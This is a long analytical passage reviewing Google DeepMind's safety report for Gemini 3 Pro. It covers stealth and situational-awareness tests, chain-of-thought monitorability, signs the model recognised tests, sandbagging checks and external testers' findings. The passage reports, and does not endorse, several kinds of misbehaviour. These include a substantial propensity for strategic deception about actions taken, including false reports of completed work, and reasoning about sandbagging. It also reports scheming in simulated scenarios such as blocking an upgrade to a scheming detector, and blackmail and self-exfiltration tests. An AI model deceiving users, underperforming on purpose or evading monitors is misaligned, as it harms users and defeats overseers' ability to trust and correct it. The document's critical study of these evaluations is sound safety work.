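Google DeepMind published the total three months later, in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04, slightly better than the human reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27 and was still under the alert threshold. If Google DeepMind didn't change the threshold in between, it must be above 1.27, which puts Gemini 3 Pro more than 0.23 below it. That fits the November verdict, but readers couldn't have worked it out at the time.

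A model can average 1.04 and still fall short of the reference solution on three tasks out of five, as it would with scores of 2.0, 1.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Mowshowitz read the published chart as similarly uneven, with Gemini 3 Pro ahead of humans on two tasks and close on a third. He also noted that the model had two hours to match what a human did in eight, but this comparison makes it look faster than it was, because on most tasks its score is the best of 16 two-hour runs.

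### Does a low automation score rule out acceleration?

Google DeepMind reports no separate test of whether Gemini 3 Pro could accelerate AI progress. It argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low even on RE-Bench is unlikely to speed up progress much. Because Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for automation, the company concluded that the model couldn't yet accelerate progress substantially either.

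The argument works well for automation itself. To replace a team, a model has to do everything the team does, and a model that can't handle short, well-defined tasks won't manage the rest. The argument works less well for acceleration, because a model can help a team without replacing it. Suppose AI did a third of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The team would finish in two-thirds of the time, which means working 50% faster. The RE-Bench score wouldn't reflect this speedup if it came from work outside the benchmark, such as fixing bugs in Google's own code.

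The argument also assumes that the model's scores are low. An average of 1.04 is low compared with Google DeepMind's threshold but about level with the human reference solutions, and readers who saw only the word "low" might have imagined much weaker performance.

The acceleration CCL's definition is also poorly suited to an assessment at launch, because it describes acceleration that has already happened. A new model can hardly meet it unless Google's staff used the model heavily before launch. The natural evidence would be a record of how much faster Google's researchers work with the model. Google's framework allows the company to base its ML R&D alert threshold on such evidence, but the FSF report includes none.

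Google's conclusion was probably still right. "Substantially" sets a high bar, and a model that only matched the Gemini 2.5 models on three of five research tasks does not obviously clear it. Mowshowitz, who criticised much of the report, called this the most important domain and accepted Google's conclusion.

### Why Google tests stealth and situational awareness

For misalignment, Google DeepMind relies on a 2025 argument by its researchers Phuong and colleagues. They identified sabotage of code, research and an organisation's decisions as the three main ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. They argued that to succeed, the model would need basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. It would also need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans. If it lacked either ability, people would probably catch it.

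This approach is attractive because a developer doesn't have to know a model's aims, which are much harder to test than its abilities. The two misalignment CCLs follow the same logic. Level 1 assumes no extra safeguards, while at level 2 Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve an objective without arousing suspicion. In one of them, it plays a customer support agent with rules to follow, and a separate system occasionally checks whether it complies. In the awareness tests, the model has to notice something about its own setup that affects whether it can finish a task.

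### The misalignment results

Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. Overall, it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, though it did clearly better on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached level 1 and therefore had not reached level 2.

These figures, like the external testers' findings, come from an earlier version of the model, and Google DeepMind doesn't report rerunning the misalignment tests on the final one. That is a little risky, because late training can change the abilities these tests measure without much effect on the general capability tests Google DeepMind used to compare the two versions.

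The report also gives inconsistent numbers of stealth tests, with five in its account of threat models and four in its account of methods. This could be a slip, or Google DeepMind could have dropped a test. One missing result could matter in a set this small, since success on a fifth test would have raised the share solved from 25% (one of four) to 40% (two of five).

Google DeepMind doesn't say how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach the CCL, so readers can't tell how close Gemini 3 Pro came. The company also has no risk acceptance criteria for misalignment, so a worse result would not automatically have counted against release. It regards its ML R&D tests as the more mature way to manage misalignment risk, so the RE-Bench verdict matters more than the summary table suggests.

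Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that stealth and awareness make a misaligned model more dangerous but are not themselves misalignment, and that a model could cause a catastrophe without them. He agreed that Gemini 3 Pro posed no catastrophic risk but doubted that its lack of stealth was the reason. He has a point, because a model that can't hide is safe only if somebody is watching and can step in quickly. Google can arrange that when its own staff use the model, but it has much less control over a customer who lets the model run unattended with access to important systems.

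The approach also depends on models continuing to lack these abilities. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently.

### Can people read the model's reasoning?

Gemini 3 Pro writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Google can search this text for signs of harmful intent as long as the text stays readable. In an addendum to the misalignment results, Google DeepMind reports that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output.

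The two measures come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They have an AI model read each chain of thought and give it two scores, each from 0 to 4. To check the model's scoring, they damaged good examples by encoding the text or deleting important steps, and the scores fell as they should.

| Rating | What the AI rater judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
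|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible ("legibility") | Whether a person can follow the text, in the language of the prompt | 99.81% | 99.98% |
| Informative ("coverage") | Whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer | 99.38% | 99.85% |

The columns may not be strictly comparable, because the Gemini 2.5 Pro figures are average scores, while Google DeepMind describes those for Gemini 3 Pro as shares of transcripts. If 99.85% is really an average, 0.6% of the transcripts could each have lost one point out of four. Either way, the scores are very high and give no sign that the model used private shorthand or gibberish.

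However, Emmons and colleagues rate chains of thought only on difficult problems that the model solved correctly. A chain of thought can get full marks for coverage even if part of it contradicts the final answer. The researchers don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer, because they believe nobody can yet measure it directly. They also warn that their method doesn't replace tests against a model that tries to hide its reasoning.

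Google DeepMind nonetheless concludes that the chain of thought "accurately reflects its reasoning in practice" on tasks where the model needs to reason. The ratings can't establish that the chain of thought is faithful because, as Mowshowitz noted, comprehensible transcripts are not necessarily faithful.

### Which training rewards touched the reasoning

The other half of the company's case concerns training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks harmless may learn to write harmless-looking text while its real reasoning happens elsewhere. Google DeepMind says it mostly avoided such rewards. It first trained Gemini 3 Pro on examples of reasoning from other models. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the company penalised long chains of thought to make the reasoning efficient. "With some minor exceptions", it calculated the other rewards without looking at the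 reasoning.

This information makes deliberate concealment less likely. A penalty on length may lead the model to leave out steps, but the coverage score should detect such omissions. The exceptions are harder to assess because Google DeepMind doesn't describe them. They could be as harmless as a reward for staying in the user's language, but a reward for avoiding alarming thoughts would encourage the concealment the company wants to prevent.

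The one full example in the addendum doesn't help much. Gemini 3 Pro is asked how many animals on a list of five, including a dolphin and an eagle, swim better than they fly. It works through the list clearly and counts three. But this is an easy task, and Emmons and colleagues exclude such tasks because a model may not need to reason in writing to solve them, so its written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. A transcript from one of the stealth tests would have been more informative.

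### Signs that Gemini 3 Pro recognised tests

Other companies' models also show evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that reason about what a grader wants and search for the scripts that will score them. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour became more common. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

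Google DeepMind found "a number of transcripts" in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly understood that it was a language model in an artificial environment, and published several excerpts. In one, the model guessed that an instruction was testing whether it could change its own settings. In another, it noticed an impossible timestamp, attributed it to a "simulation artifact" and continued. It also reasoned about whether the reviewer in a stealth test might be another AI model.

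In a brief search of training outputs, Google DeepMind also found at least one case in which the model suspected that a long conversation was a memory test. When tasks seemed contradictory or impossible, the model's reasoning could become strangely emotional. One transcript contained the words "My trust in reality is fading" and a table-flipping emoticon. The company calls this early work and says that being aware of oversight during training may make a model more likely to underperform deliberately.

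These excerpts are a valuable disclosure, but Google DeepMind doesn't say what share of transcripts they represent. "A number of transcripts" could mean five in 10,000 or half of them, which would affect the test results very differently.

Gemini 3 Pro's ability to spot several of the tests also complicates the safety argument, because Google DeepMind counts the model's poor situational awareness as a reason for confidence. Both findings can be true, since suspecting a test is easier than using facts about one's own setup to achieve something. But a low score on the 11 situational awareness challenges doesn't show that the model is unaware of being tested.

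### How far can spot checks rule out sandbagging?

Sandbagging means underperforming on purpose, for instance to avoid looking dangerous. It would undermine every verdict in the FSF report that depends on a low score. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in all domains, had people read transcripts from the ML R&D and misalignment tests, and found no examples.

Google DeepMind doesn't say how many transcripts reviewers read, and "spot checks" doesn't suggest a large number. A sample size would make the finding easier to interpret. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and found no sandbagging, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 3% of all transcripts. With 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%.

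This calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise sandbagging whenever they see it. They can do that only if the model mentions it in its reasoning or fails suspiciously. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. The sandbagging check is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the reasoning is faithful, but the addendum mainly shows that it is readable.

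In one of the published excerpts, the model considered whether to "sandbag" by completing only its ordinary tasks and giving up the secret goal that the test had set. It decided against this because its instructions called the secret goal important. That rejection supports Google DeepMind's finding, and the excerpt suggests that thoughts of sandbagging do sometimes appear in the model's text.

The much lower score on one stealth challenge also deserved a specific explanation, because a generally stronger model that gets worse at a test of dangerous ability is what sandbagging would look like from outside. The drop could have an innocent explanation, such as a change in training or a poor fit between the model and the task, and nothing in the report points to sandbagging. But Google DeepMind doesn't say whether anyone read the transcripts from that challenge.

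None of this makes sandbagging likely. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges and matched human solutions on RE-Bench, and a model trying to look harmless would probably have done worse. Sandbagging is a greater risk where results were close to zero, especially on the 13 newer cyber challenges, which largely determine the cyber verdict. Google DeepMind mentions only automated checks for sandbagging in the cyber tests.

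### Evidence from outside Google

There is little independent evidence on Gemini 3 Pro, but some of it suggests that the model was too quick to treat requests as tests. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when a newsletter writer asked the model to edit an article about recent AI news, it treated the article as fiction. It also treated the date it had received, 18 November 2025, as a future date and GPT-5 as nonexistent. In another chat, its reasoning included the claim that Gemini 3 itself did not exist.

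These conversations come from one user, and the writer saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the writer says the experiments are easy to repeat, and the behaviour resembles the distrust of reality that Google DeepMind found in training. If the model treats real work as a test, its behaviour in tests and in use might differ less than critics fear. This mistake could also cause harm in use, because a model that treats nothing as real may take less care over consequences.

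The post also reports that Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a unique marker that the benchmark's makers put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. The writer infers that Google trained the model on a broad set of benchmarks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the marker could also have come from web pages that quote it. If the inference is correct, the model's training data included many examples of what tests look like.

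*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports, by contrast, that frontier models mentioned being in a test only at an "extremely low" rate. The paper studies models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, and includes Gemini 3 Pro. The difference may come from the tasks, because a model has less reason to doubt an ordinary-looking assignment than a date it believes to be impossible.

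But a low rate of such remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested, because it can recognise a test without writing so. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore treat the rate as a lower bound. They showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87. Gemini 3 Pro, which was released between the two, isn't among the models they name, but it can probably also tell tests from real use much better than chance. Models may recognise fewer tests when nobody asks them to.

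Awareness can also distort results in ways that a search for sandbagging would miss. In a later study, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined how Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved in scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. The model behaved better than usual when its reasoning described the scenario as a safety test or a trap, but worse when it described a puzzle or a simulation, apparently because it treated breaking the rules as the intended solution or treated the scenario as having no real stakes. The researchers don't claim that these interpretations caused the behaviour, and they studied a successor to Gemini 3 Pro. But if Gemini 3 Pro reacted similarly, a test of its honesty could overstate or understate how often it would deceive real users.

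## Who tested Gemini 3 Pro from outside Google, and what did they find?

Google named four outside organisations in connection with Gemini 3: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The FSF report summarises the outside findings but calls the testers only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't match any finding to an organisation. Most of the findings support the verdict that Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL. The most troubling is that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Searches turn up no Gemini 3 Pro results published by any of the four under its own name.

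### What Google said about the testers

In the launch announcement, Pichai and his colleagues said Google had worked on evaluations with unnamed specialists and had let "bodies like the UK AISI" use the model early. They also said that Google had received independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more".

UK AISI could use Gemini 3 Pro before the public did. This early access doesn't establish that the institute finished an independent assessment and reached a view. The announcement doesn't say how long before release the access began, what the institute tested, or whether Google received the results in time to act on them. It was still an improvement on the arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received only after release.

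The wording also leaves it unclear who else belongs on each list. "Bodies like" could cover UK AISI's American counterpart or no other government body, and "and more" means at least one tester isn't named.

Three of the four named organisations are easy to describe:

- UK AISI, the British government's testing body, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
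- Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and tests models for it before release.
- Dreadnode is a security company. SecurityWeek reports that its founders are Will Pearce, who led AI red teaming at the chip maker Nvidia, and Nick Landers, a former head of research at the security firm NetSPI. One of its products is a training ground for AI agents that carry out cyber attacks.

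Vaultis is harder to identify. Google doesn't describe it, and searches turn up no website or account of its work.

### The research agreement with UK AISI

On 11 December 2025, just over three weeks after the launch, Google DeepMind announced a new memorandum of understanding (MOU) on research with UK AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the two sides will share models, data and ideas, and publish joint reports. They plan to work on monitoring models' written reasoning, on models that harm users' wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and on AI's possible effects on the economy. UK AISI also calls the agreement "a new research MOU".

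The agreement is therefore no evidence about what UK AISI found in Gemini 3 Pro, or even that it tested the model. Isaac and Larter say that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since 2023 "to test our most capable models", but for testing of Gemini 3 specifically, they name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. That earlier work and the early access Google announced in November make it likely that UK AISI tested Gemini 3 Pro, though neither post says so.

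### The findings by domain

The table gives every finding that Google DeepMind attributes to external testers in the FSF report.

| Domain | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Red teaming based on scenarios | Possible time savings for technically trained users; minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained ones |
| Radiological and nuclear | A series of evaluations | "Moderate" potential for malign misuse; answers not complete or actionable enough for significant uplift |
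| Cybersecurity | Realistic attack tasks, compared with human performance | Faster than humans on some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering; weaker on hard tasks |
| Harmful manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy | A low rate of overtly harmful replies |
| ML R&D | Tests of the ability to sabotage AI research | Greater ability than earlier Gemini models, but no consistent success at complex, multi-step sabotage |
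| Misalignment | Situations in which the model could gain from deception, scheming or sabotage | A substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances |

Google DeepMind says the results are consistent with its own in the first three domains and in ML R&D. It calls the manipulation results a "useful complement" to its own tests, which measured something different.

The chemical and biological result is the most informative about who benefits from the model. "Negative" value means the model sometimes left less trained users worse off, which fits the laboratory trial in which novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it. The time savings for trained users are more relevant to the CCL, which isn't limited to novices, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much time they saved.

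The radiological and nuclear result is less clearly consistent with Google DeepMind's own. The testers rated Gemini 3 Pro moderate on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic, while Google DeepMind's red teaming had found "minimal" uplift in the same domains. Both ratings could be right, because a model that accurately repeats public information might have some potential for misuse and still add little to what an attacker could find online. But the report doesn't define the ratings, so readers can't check whether the testers meant this.

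In cybersecurity, the model predictably did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The finding on speed matters more, because expert time is a large part of the cost of high-impact attacks. Readers would need to know how much faster the model was and on how many tasks. They would also need to know how hard the "hard" tasks were, since Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 challenges that Google DeepMind itself labels hard.

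On sabotage, the testers concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to be able to cause catastrophic harm on its own by sabotaging AI research inside the company. Google DeepMind's experts agreed because the model couldn't yet reliably carry out a complex sabotage from start to finish without intervention. The success rate is missing here too, and "does not consistently succeed" could describe a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts or one that succeeds in half. At 5%, 200 attempts would produce about ten successes and 190 failures, any of which might alert the staff. A model that succeeded half the time would be much more worrying.

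### What a low rate in 75,000 prompts can hide

The manipulation test was by far the largest external test that Google DeepMind reports. It measured whether the model produces harmful replies, but the CCL depends on whether the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. The testers used their own automated classifier, which subject matter experts had validated, to identify overtly harmful replies.

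Google DeepMind doesn't publish the rate. A rate of 0.1% would mean about 75 harmful replies, and a rate of 2% about 1,500. With a sample this large, the testers could have estimated a rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point if the prompts were varied and the classifier was accurate.

Later evidence suggests that the average may also have hidden a serious weakness. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recently released models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak.

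The two results are compatible. If 500 of the 75,000 prompts directly asked for extremist persuasion and the model complied with all of them, the overall rate would still be only 0.7%. The testers may have included few such requests, or their classifier may have counted fewer replies as overtly harmful than Kowal and colleagues would have. Readers would need a breakdown by type of request to tell these explanations apart.

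Kowal and colleagues' result shows that "low" was a poor guide to how the released model would respond to someone who simply asked it for extremist persuasion. They measured whether the model would try to persuade, so their result doesn't show that the model reached the manipulation CCL.

### The deception finding and Google's response

The external testers tested Gemini 3 Pro for two kinds of misaligned behaviour. They examined whether it would deceive a user or developer about actions it had taken, and whether it would sabotage research in unmonitored scenarios that imitated AI research inside a company. Google DeepMind reports the finding on strategic deception but gives no separate result for the unmonitored research scenarios. The sabotage finding under ML R&D can't substitute for that result, because it concerns the model's abilities rather than its tendencies.

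Google DeepMind's experts reviewed the deception tests and accepted that similar behaviour could occur in real use, when the model carries out tasks for someone as an agent. They expected such situations to be rare and described the possible effects as "user experience impacts". They judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness.

The response is reasonable when it comes to severe harm. A model that deceives people clumsily will probably get caught before it can do something catastrophic, and the testers did catch Gemini 3 Pro. But they were looking for deception, in situations built to reveal it. An ordinary user who asks an agent to check 400 invoices may have no reason to doubt a plausible report that it checked them all, so the agent could mislead that user without special stealth.

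"User experience impacts" understates that problem. A business could lose money or ship faulty software because it believed a false report. Such harm falls outside the FSF, which covers only severe risks, so the model card is the natural place to warn developers about it, but deception is not one of the two main risks Google DeepMind names there.

The reply also calls the situations "rare," but that doesn't establish how many users they would affect. If they arose in one of every 10,000 agent tasks, and the model deceived the user in half of those, ten million tasks would produce 500 deceptions. Google DeepMind publishes neither rate and doesn't describe the situations, so developers can't avoid them.

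The argument about severe harm has its own weakness, because it depends on a general claim about stealth and awareness that Google DeepMind had also made in a public safety case. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and raised "substantive new concerns" that materially affect the case's scope. They also warn that developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. Both points are reasons not to treat Gemini 3 Pro's low stealth score as conclusive, though neither shows that Google was wrong about the model.

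*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a later post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester probed for it more aggressively. The models tested include Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, the model reviews a code change that would upgrade the system used to detect scheming, so a misaligned model would have a motive to find an excuse to block it.

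These rates broadly fit the external testers' phrase "limited circumstances". However, the post also describes a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from the Gemini 2.5 models to the Gemini 3 models. Some misbehaviour came from the models treating the task as a test of deception that they ought to pass. If Gemini 3 Pro also reasoned this way in the external tests, it could be less likely to deceive real users than the testers' finding suggests.

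### Why Google relied on tests of an earlier version

Google DeepMind relied on outside tests of an earlier version because its own comparison had shown no material change in capability. Testing early also has a practical advantage, since waiting for the final version would either delay the launch or leave testers very little time.

Google's reason is most convincing for findings about ability, such as speed at hacking tasks or skill at sabotage. It is less convincing for the deception tests and the 75,000 prompts, which measured how the model tends to behave. Late training can make a model more honest or more willing to answer harmful requests without making it more capable. Google DeepMind ran limited further CBRN tests of its own on the final version as a precaution, but it doesn't mention anyone repeating the deception tests.

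### The missing terms of access

Google DeepMind says the testing was independent and that the testers chose their own methods. But independence also depends on the terms the testers worked under, and the FSF report leaves out most of those terms.

It doesn't say how long the testers had. A team with four days may have to run the tests it already has, instead of building tools that bring out a model's abilities, as a team with two months can. A finding that the model struggled with hard cyber tasks is therefore much stronger evidence if the testers had two months.

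It is also unclear which safeguards were on during the outside tests. Google DeepMind calls the results a "helpful baseline" for predicting how safety will improve "as we deploy further mitigations", which suggests that the tested version lacked some later protections, but it doesn't say which. As with Google DeepMind's own weapons tests, if safeguards were on, incomplete answers would be weaker evidence that the model couldn't give complete ones. For the 75,000 prompts, by contrast, a low rate would be more reassuring if safeguards were off. OpenAI has been more specific about its work with UK AISI, saying that it provided models with certain guardrails removed and selectively disabled other protections during testing.

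Access to a model's reasoning also matters, particularly in tests for deception, because a tester who can read the chain of thought may be able to tell a deliberate lie from a mistake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) state in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google DeepMind does not say whether its external testers could read Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning.

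The report also doesn't say who paid the testers. The only funder it names is the Frontier Model Forum, which helped pay for the laboratory trial of older models. A testing company that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be tactful, though payment alone wouldn't discredit the findings, since someone has to fund expert testing.

Readers can't tell whether the testers were free to publish, or whether they saw Google DeepMind's summary of their work before it came out. If they could not publish, readers can't infer from their silence whether they agree with the summary.

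In August 2026, nine months after Gemini 3 Pro's launch, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a stricter, "double-blind" evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model with partners including the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The partners' test questions stay confidential so that they don't end up in later models' training data and contaminate the benchmarks.

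### Can the findings be matched to the testers?

Judging by the specialisms of the named organisations, Apollo Research is the most likely source of the deception and sabotage findings. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also from November 2025, covered deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo concluded that the model was likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, which is close to the wording in Google DeepMind's report.

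But UK AISI does similar work. Souly and colleagues had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research, a setup much like the scenarios in the FSF report's misalignment section. Those findings could have come from either organisation or both.

The cyber findings fit Dreadnode, but again there are other candidates. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, says in its post *A Frontier Fortnight* that it was a "trusted partner" in several model releases over a few weeks in late 2025. Its examples include work for Anthropic and OpenAI, so this doesn't establish that it tested Gemini 3 Pro. Google doesn't give enough information about Vaultis to connect it with any domain.

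The testers' own publications don't resolve the question. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists 16 assessments it contributed to developers' safety documents up to July 2026, none of them for Google. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. UK AISI's alignment study covers three Claude models and GPT-5, and its trends report combines results from two years of testing. Searches turn up nothing by Dreadnode or Vaultis on Gemini 3 Pro, and no UK AISI report on the model. These organisations may have published something that is hard to find, or given their results only to Google.

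Apollo disclosed in its list that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. Readers of the FSF report can't tell whether any of Gemini 3 Pro's testers had similar reservations.

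## How does the report compare with those for other models?

Gemini 3 Pro was the only Gemini model with an FSF report for about nine months. Google released several newer models in that time, for which it gave a short summary or cited an older model's results. The next FSF report came with Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose model card is dated August 2026, and Google published a 217-page report for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Anthropic had already written in more detail than Google about how a model behaves when it has a reason to deceive or disobey.

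### Other developers' documents

Google DeepMind's own misalignment tests of Gemini 3 Pro measured whether the model could evade oversight, not how often it would try. Anthropic took a different approach in its system card for an earlier Claude model, where the alignment assessment begins on page 23 and reaches sandbagging only around page 33. The assessment has separate subsections on self-exfiltration (a model's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control), opportunistic blackmail and the goals the model states.

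The closest equivalent in the Gemini 3 Pro report is the external testers' finding of strategic deception in "certain limited circumstances". A developer who knows that blackmail came up in testing can keep a model away from private correspondence or have a person approve its messages. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the circumstances in which the deception occurred, so readers of its report can't take similar precautions.

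xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published two months before Gemini 3 Pro's release, also treats a model's tendencies as a subject of their own. It has a section on "concerning propensities" next to sections on abuse and dual-use capabilities. xAI ran all of its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". Google DeepMind reported results from the final version of Gemini 3 Pro for hacking, manipulation and AI research, but relied on an earlier version for misalignment, most of the CBRN tests and all of the outside testing. In both cases, readers have to trust the company that little changed before release.

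OpenAI's documents make it easier to tell who tested a model. Apollo Research publicly lists its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from the same month as Gemini 3 Pro, so readers can attribute the conclusion to Apollo and ask Apollo about it. They can't do either with any of the outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro.

### What Google published for later models

| Model | Date of card | Basis for the severe-risk verdict | FSF report of its own |
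|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro's results | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own full evaluation | No, a results table in the card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus cyber tests | No |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus cyber tests | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own evaluation | Yes |
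| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash's results | None mentioned |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Its own evaluation | Yes, 217 pages |

In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, four months after Google shut that model down. To find out how Google had assessed Gemini 3.6 Flash for severe risks, readers had to go from that model's card to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, and then to the Gemini 3 Pro report.

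Readers must follow a longer chain of references to find the description of the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which refers them to the one before, and so on through five cards back to Gemini 3 Pro's. The model has some knowledge of events up to March 2026, so Google must have added data after it wrote the description in Gemini 3 Pro's card. The broad types of source may be the same, but readers cannot check this.

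### Gemini 3 Flash and the argument from a stronger model

In its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind first explained why it relied on an earlier assessment. Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, and Gemini 3 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Pro but less capable, so Google DeepMind considered Gemini 3 Flash unlikely to reach any CCL and used the earlier results to approve its release.

This is a sensible way to use limited testing time. If the CCLs describe what a model can do, and a stronger related model can't do it, full testing of the weaker model will rarely show that it can.

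The argument is weaker when price matters, as it does in hacking. Suppose Model A costs $4 per attempt and has a 1% chance of solving a challenge each time, while Model B costs $1 and has a 0.5% chance. With $300, an attacker can run Model A 75 times, for about a 53% chance of at least one success, or Model B 300 times, for about a 78% chance. Model B is less capable per attempt but more useful to this attacker. Google DeepMind doesn't discuss price in its argument for Gemini 3 Flash, although it sells Flash models partly on their low cost.

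### Gemini 3.1 Pro's short summary

Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, so Google DeepMind couldn't use the same argument. It ran a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and concluded that the model had reached no CCL. But it published the results only as a table at the end of a nine-page model card, which Mowshowitz criticized as a quick summary.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail on evaluations and safeguards. That report explains the methods, if they stayed the same, but it doesn't include the new model's results. The gap is largest in cybersecurity, where Google DeepMind did extra testing but doesn't say how many of the 13 complete attack simulations Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. Gemini 3 Pro had solved none of them.

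The card also doesn't mention external testers, so readers can't tell whether anyone outside Google examined the model or whether it was as prone to deception as its predecessor.

In some places, though, the short table is more informative than the 25-page report. It gives both models' average RE-Bench scores, which Google DeepMind had left out in November. It also shows that on one task Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. On cybersecurity, Google DeepMind says that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of running the model, and showed no greater ability even with a large budget. Google DeepMind had published nothing as specific about Gemini 3 Pro's Deep Think mode.

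### What changed in version 3.1 of the framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article by a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, notes that this was the only version published without a press release. Several of the framework's provisions affect what Google has to assess and what readers can expect to see.

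In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind said it would assess the risks again if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google DeepMind must also believe the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable. A model can therefore improve a great deal without needing a new assessment.

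The extra condition makes sense for a model that has improved at translation, for example. However, Google has to judge, before it runs the full tests, whether the justification still holds. It may use lighter versions of its early warning evaluations to help it decide, but the framework doesn't require it to publish the decision or its reasons.

Version 3.1 introduces tracked capability levels (TCLs), which cover risks of "significant" harm, below the "severe" harm that defines a CCL. One TCL covers CBRN and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind defines the second almost exactly as it defined the first misalignment CCL, which it applied to Gemini 3 Pro without any rule for accepting or rejecting the model. The TCL has such a rule, which requires Google to periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk once a model reaches that level, including the risk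 from high-risk uses inside the company.

This gives misalignment more weight in a release decision and gives Google DeepMind more to report. But the same capability is now listed under "significant" harm, and the second misalignment CCL, for models that could undermine control even under monitoring, is gone. The GovAI researcher calls the new definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests Google would use to decide whether a model meets it.

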